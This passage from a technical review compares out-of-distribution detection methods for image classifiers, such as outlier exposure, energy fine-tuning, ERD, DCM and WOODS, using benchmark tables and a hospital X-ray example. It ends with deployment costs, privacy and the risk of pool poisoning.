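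Weitang Liu and others introduced energy fine-tuning in 2020. It uses the energy E(x), which WOODS later adopted as its score, and adds two penalties to the classification loss, one for known inputs with high energy and one for outliers with low energy:

λ · (E_train[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_aux[max(0, m_out − E(x))²])

E_train and E_aux are averages over the two datasets, and m_in and m_out are target energies. Suppose m_in is −10 and m_out is −2. A training image with an energy of −7 is 3 above its target, so its penalty is 9, while one at −12 has no penalty. An outlier at −5 also has a penalty of 9, because its energy should be at least −2.

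### What this training estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which score each loss would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. They call two scores equivalent if both have the same AUROC for every possible pair of known and unknown distributions, which happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores also have the same FPR95.

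The central quantity is the probability that an input came from the training set rather than the auxiliary dataset:

q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_aux(x))

A two-class classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart estimates q directly. Under outlier exposure, the ideal classifier gives class y the probability

q(x) · P(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / C

where P(y | x) is the true probability of class y among known inputs. The top probability therefore depends both on q and on how clear the correct class is. Under energy fine-tuning, the ideal energy is

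m_out − q(x) · (m_out − m_in)

with λ = 1 in the formula for q. This depends on q alone. With the targets above, an input that has a 75% chance of coming from the training set gets an energy of −8. The classification loss doesn't interfere, because adding the same number to all of the network's outputs changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

The two scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten known diagnoses. One X-ray has q = 0.9, but two diagnoses fit it equally well. Another has q = 0.5 and one clear diagnosis. Outlier exposure gives the first a top probability of 0.46 and the second 0.55, so it ranks the first as more unknown. Energy fine-tuning gives them energies of −9.2 and −6, so it ranks the second as more unknown.

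If the test outliers follow the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, q gives the best possible ranking, and outlier exposure ranks inputs differently. If the distributions differ, the classifier's uncertainty may help, and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that a score that includes it depends less on the choice of auxiliary dataset. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the methods performed similarly when trained the same way.

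The analysis also covers detectors that estimate only the density of known inputs, which are equivalent to detectors trained to separate known inputs from uniform noise. A network trained to tell photographs from noise learns little about other photographs. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues observed that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

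### Why the choice of outliers matters

The earlier Gaussian example shows what q implies for a poorly matched auxiliary dataset. Known inputs come from N(0, 1) and unknown ones from N(2, 1). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector flags the right tail and catches 64% of the unknown inputs.

If the auxiliary outliers follow N(3, 1), q falls steadily as x rises, so the detector also flags the right tail and catches the same 64%. The outliers only need to differ from the known inputs in the same direction as the unknown ones do. If half of them follow N(3, 1) and half follow N(−3, 1), the detector flags both tails and catches 52%, no more than a detector trained without outliers. If they all follow N(−3, 1), it flags the left tail and catches about one unknown input in 7,500. A larger auxiliary dataset wouldn't change any of these results.

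A pool that contains the unknown inputs always gives a training signal in the right direction, but a weaker one than a clean sample of unknown inputs would give. At the best threshold, a pool with π = 0.1 is only 26% denser than the known distribution. A clean sample from N(2, 1) would be 3.6 times as dense as the known distribution there, so a network could learn the difference from far fewer examples.

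A test pool therefore usually differs from an auxiliary dataset in two ways. Its outliers resemble those in the test, which improves detection, but they are also unlabelled and mixed with known inputs, which makes them harder to learn from. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the same method with matching and non-matching outliers, and with and without labels. No single study here runs all of these tests, but together the studies cover most of them.

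### A web collection against a matching pool

Țifrea and colleagues trained outlier exposure on TinyImages, a collection of small web photographs, regardless of the test outliers. ERD learned from a pool in which half the images were unknowns from the same source as the test outliers. The plain ensemble used neither a pool nor an auxiliary dataset. The table gives AUROC on fresh images.

| Known images | Unknown images | Plain ensemble | Outlier exposure | ERD |
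|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Half of SVHN's classes | The other half | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Half of CIFAR-10's classes | The other half | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The other half | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Outlier exposure matched ERD on the first two pairs but trailed it on all three near OOD splits. It did worse than the plain ensemble on half of the six pairs, though the ensemble had the advantage of five networks. Outlier exposure did best with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. The CIFAR images came from the Tiny Images collection, so the auxiliary dataset probably resembled the test outliers in that case. But it contained little that would help a network tell one house number from another.

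Choi and colleagues' comparison comes closer to isolating the choice of data, because DCM and outlier exposure use the same loss. The auxiliary dataset was the full collection of 80 million images, about 13,000 times the size of DCM's pool of 6,000. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and each method catching 95% of unknown images, outlier exposure flagged 6.6% of known images as unknown, and energy fine-tuning flagged 3.4%. DCM flagged 1.0% with the top probability as its score and 0.3% with the energy.

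The gap was far larger on CIFAR-100. The table shows the percentage of known images wrongly flagged as unknown, again with 95% of unknown images caught. DCM scores each image by its highest class probability.

| Unknown images | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning | DCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 58.0 | 40.4 | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 77.0 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 5.9 |
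| LSUN (scenes) | 75.6 | 59.1 | 65.6 | 1.1 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 77.6 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 2.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 2.6 |

On TinyImageNet, energy fine-tuning did worse than the ordinary classifier, which was trained without outliers. The Mahalanobis distance, which also needs no outliers for training, flagged only 37.3% on average, although Choi and colleagues tuned it on the test images. They ran the two auxiliary methods with weights released by the methods' developers. Those networks were trained on all 50,000 labelled images, while DCM had 40,000, so the amount of labelled data doesn't explain DCM's lead.

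The auxiliary methods clearly outperformed DCM in one of the harder tests, with CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 unknown. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.931 and energy fine-tuning 0.940, compared with 0.876 for DCM. When catching 95% of unknown images, outlier exposure wrongly flagged 28.3% of known ones, compared with 57.5% for DCM. This may be because the CIFAR images and the auxiliary dataset come from the same source. DCM's pool had only 1,000 unknown images, about ten for each of the 100 unfamiliar classes, while the auxiliary dataset could supply far more similar images.

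The advantage disappeared when the datasets switched roles, which weakens that explanation. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, outlier exposure scored 0.752 and energy fine-tuning 0.773, both below DCM's 0.808. The auxiliary dataset came from the same source in both tests. It may be harder to teach a network that outliers lie outside 100 varied classes than outside ten.

Developers can also generate outliers instead of collecting them. Choi and colleagues compared DCM with published results for three methods that do this. The strongest on CIFAR-100 was Dream-OOD, which creates outlier images with a diffusion model. Its AUROC averaged 0.901 over five collections, compared with 0.929 for DCM, though Dream-OOD was slightly ahead on three of the five, including Places365 and Textures. DCM's advantage over Dream-OOD was much smaller than its advantage over outlier exposure, even though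 DCM's pool contained images from each test collection.

### How much of the gap comes from matching

Țifrea and colleagues also tested outlier exposure with a better auxiliary dataset. The unknown images were pictures of the known classes with blur, noise or another corruption. For each type of corruption, outlier exposure was trained on severely corrupted images and tested on mildly corrupted ones, or the reverse. ERD was trained on the same pool it scored, so the corruption matched in both type and strength. The table shows AUROC averaged over all corruption types.

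| Known data | Corruption in the test | Outlier exposure, TinyImages | Outlier exposure, same corruption | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mild | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Severe | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mild | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Severe | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The better-matched outliers closed about 70% to 90% of the gap, so most of ERD's advantage over ordinary outlier exposure in this test came from having suitable outliers, not from how it trained its networks.

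Averaging obscures some poor results. For the hardest type of severe corruption on CIFAR-10, the matched outliers raised the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.78, while ERD reached 0.98. Mild versions of some corruptions may be too faint to teach a network much about severe ones, whereas ERD's pool contained the severe versions.

A hospital could use matched outliers in this way for faults it can foresee, such as a blurred image or a patient positioned incorrectly, because its staff can produce examples, but it can't produce X-rays of a disease that nobody has seen.

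### Outlier exposure on a contaminated dataset

Du and colleagues report an average miss rate of 18.9% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.9% for SAL. But as in the WOODS experiments, they trained it on the mixed pool, which was 90% known inputs, instead of a separate auxiliary dataset. The 18.9% therefore measures how well the loss tolerates contamination, not how a clean auxiliary dataset would compare with a pool.

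Energy fine-tuning also trained on the pool and missed 19.7% of the unknown images. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning both did well when the unknown images were easy to recognise, missing less than 2% of house numbers. But on Places365, outlier exposure missed 60.2% and energy fine-tuning 54.7%, while WOODS missed 29.6% and SAL 3.5%.

Known inputs in the pool don't change the order in which q ranks inputs, so the high miss rates must come from limited data and imperfect training. In the earlier test of this loss by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the miss rate fell from 30.7% to 10.4% when the unknown share of the pool rose from 10% to 100%. A detector trained on clean, matching outliers would achieve the lower rate.

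Even so, training on contaminated outliers of the right kind worked better than training on none. The best detector without a pool in Du and colleagues' table was ASH, which removes many of the network's internal activations before computing a score. It missed 42.8% of unknown images, more than twice the share missed by outlier exposure trained on the contaminated pool.

### The same outliers with and without labels

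Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested the opposite case, in which the pool's outliers don't match those in the test. The known data were 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four diseased and one healthy. The outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning received these photographs labelled as outliers, while WOODS received them mixed with 1,505 unlabelled leaf photographs. The test outliers were photographs of cars, textures and flowers from three other collections.

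The table gives AUROC. The method with separate outputs gives each class its own probability, as Li and Shelhamer did with Tent. The method with an extra class adds a sixth output for outliers.

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate outputs | None | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| WOODS | Mixed with leaves | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
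| Outlier exposure | Labelled | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Labelled | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | Labelled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

WOODS performed worse than every method that used labelled outliers. On flowers it also performed worse than the separate outputs, which used no outliers. Another detector that used no outliers measured the distance from each image to its five nearest training images in the ordinary classifier's features, and achieved an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers.

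This result is consistent with the earlier ones. Because all the methods had the same outliers, the pool lost its usual advantage of containing the right kind of outlier, but still had no labels. A pool with the wrong outliers is in effect a contaminated auxiliary dataset. WOODS had shown the same weakness on house numbers when its pool contained random pictures instead. To measure the pool's usual advantage, Shah would have had to mix some of the flowers into it.

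Some of the gap may also arise because WOODS is hard to train. In Shah's first attempt, the penalty weight that enforces the false-alarm limit grew past 20, and accuracy on validation images fell by 20%. Shah stabilised the training by capping the weight at 5, doubling the false-alarm limit to 10% and updating the multipliers a hundred times more slowly. These changes came from small searches on a single computer, so better settings may exist. Outlier exposure was also unstable when trained from scratch on this dataset, and worked only as fine-tuning.

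Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound, because it has labelled outliers from the start, and names energy fine-tuning the best practical method. But energy fine-tuning used the same labelled outliers, so a developer who has them could use either method. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis, the two methods would also rank inputs the same way in the ideal case, so the difference between 0.952 and 0.999 probably comes from training. The extra-class network started from general ImageNet weights, while the others continued from the leaf classifier.

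The near-perfect scores suggest that the task was fairly easy. Shah calls the flowers near OOD, but a flower differs from an apple leaf much more than one leaf disease differs from another. Shah removed several rarer leaf conditions from the original dataset. Using those as the unknown inputs would have been closer to the hospital's problem.

Shah thinks real pools will probably contain more than 50% unknown inputs, and therefore expects WOODS to do better in practice. Most other work assumes that unknown inputs are the minority. Du and colleagues use 10% unknown inputs because they expect most inputs in practice to be known. The hospital's share of unknown inputs could be 1%.

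### Large pretrained encoders without a pool

Pretraining on a very large dataset is another way to learn about unfamiliar inputs in advance. The pretrained network, called an *encoder*, turns each input into features, which a detector can compare without a test pool or explicit outliers. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k beat ERD on the CIFAR splits, but its pretraining data included the "unknown" classes.

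Țifrea and colleagues also tried this transformer on images unlike its pretraining data. When some types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST were known and others unknown, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.94 for a five-copy ERD. On the retinal photographs it scored 0.61, against ERD's 0.91. On unseen conditions in chest X-rays it scored 0.54 for both frontal and side views, barely better than guessing, while ERD scored 0.77 on the side views but only 0.46 on the frontal ones. The transformer had an advantage in these comparisons, because Țifrea and colleagues tried three scoring methods for it and reported the best result on each dataset. Larger versions and longer fine-tuning didn't help.

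Their explanation is that an encoder trained on everyday photographs places all X-rays in one small region of its feature space, where familiar and new diseases are hard to separate. An encoder trained on millions of X-rays might do better. A fair test would have to exclude the new disease from the encoder's pretraining data, which is hard to check for very large collections.

The transformer comparison dates from 2022, and encoders have improved since, so it probably understates what detectors without a pool can do today. More recent tests with CLIP still show a gain from adaptation, at least on far OOD inputs, where TINS missed far fewer unknown images than CSP, which uses a fixed word list. But TINS missed more than half of the images chosen to resemble ImageNet, so near OOD detection remains difficult even with both a large encoder and adaptation.

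### Costs and risks in use

Preparing an auxiliary dataset means collecting images and removing any that show known classes. This work happens once, before the detector goes into use. A suitable dataset may also become unavailable. The maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because some of its category names were derogatory, so Choi and colleagues relied on weights trained earlier and couldn't repeat the training with other random seeds.

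A test pool accumulates during normal use, but the detector has to be refitted to each new pool. Refitting can take little computing time. ERD's fine-tuning took minutes, compared with about an hour for the transformer. Checking may take more effort, since each refitted detector has a new threshold and may make new kinds of mistake. A hospital that has to approve every change to its medical software would need to approve a detector again each week if it refitted it weekly, whereas it could approve a detector trained on an auxiliary dataset once.

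Collecting a pool also delays detection. If the first patients with a new disease arrive on Monday and the hospital refits on Friday, the detector can't learn from their X-rays until then. A detector trained in advance on auxiliary outliers could flag the first patient, provided that it learned from those outliers to notice what makes the disease look unusual. The hospital could run both, using the fixed detector to screen patients as they arrive and the refitted one to search each week's pool for cases the first one missed.

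Privacy is a larger concern with a test pool than with a public auxiliary dataset, because the pool consists of patients' own images. The hospital may need permission to train on them, and a network that memorises them may retain information about individual patients. If a patient later asks the hospital to delete an X-ray, the hospital may have to refit the detector without that image. Training on public auxiliary images doesn't require the patients' records, though a collection gathered from the web may contain photographs of people who never agreed to be in it.

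Attackers can also manipulate a pool by submitting inputs to it. Suppose 10% of familiar X-rays show pneumonia, and an attacker adds 1,000 ordinary pneumonia X-rays to a pool of 10,000 that already has 1,000 of them. Pneumonia then makes up 18% of the pool, so a density-ratio detector scores it as more anomalous than every other familiar disease. If the hospital sets the threshold to flag 5% of familiar X-rays, the detector will wrongly flag about half of all pneumonia patients. The attacker could also submit many copies of one obvious outlier, so that a filter such as SAL's selects those and misses a rarer new disease.

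AdaDetect's limit on false discoveries still holds in such cases, since its proof places no conditions on the unknown inputs, and Rejectron's guarantee explicitly covers adversarial pools. DCM, WOODS and SAL have no comparable protection. An attacker can also tamper with an auxiliary dataset, for example by planting images on websites where developers collect them. But the attacker has to do this before training, and developers can inspect a fixed collection once instead of checking a new pool every week.
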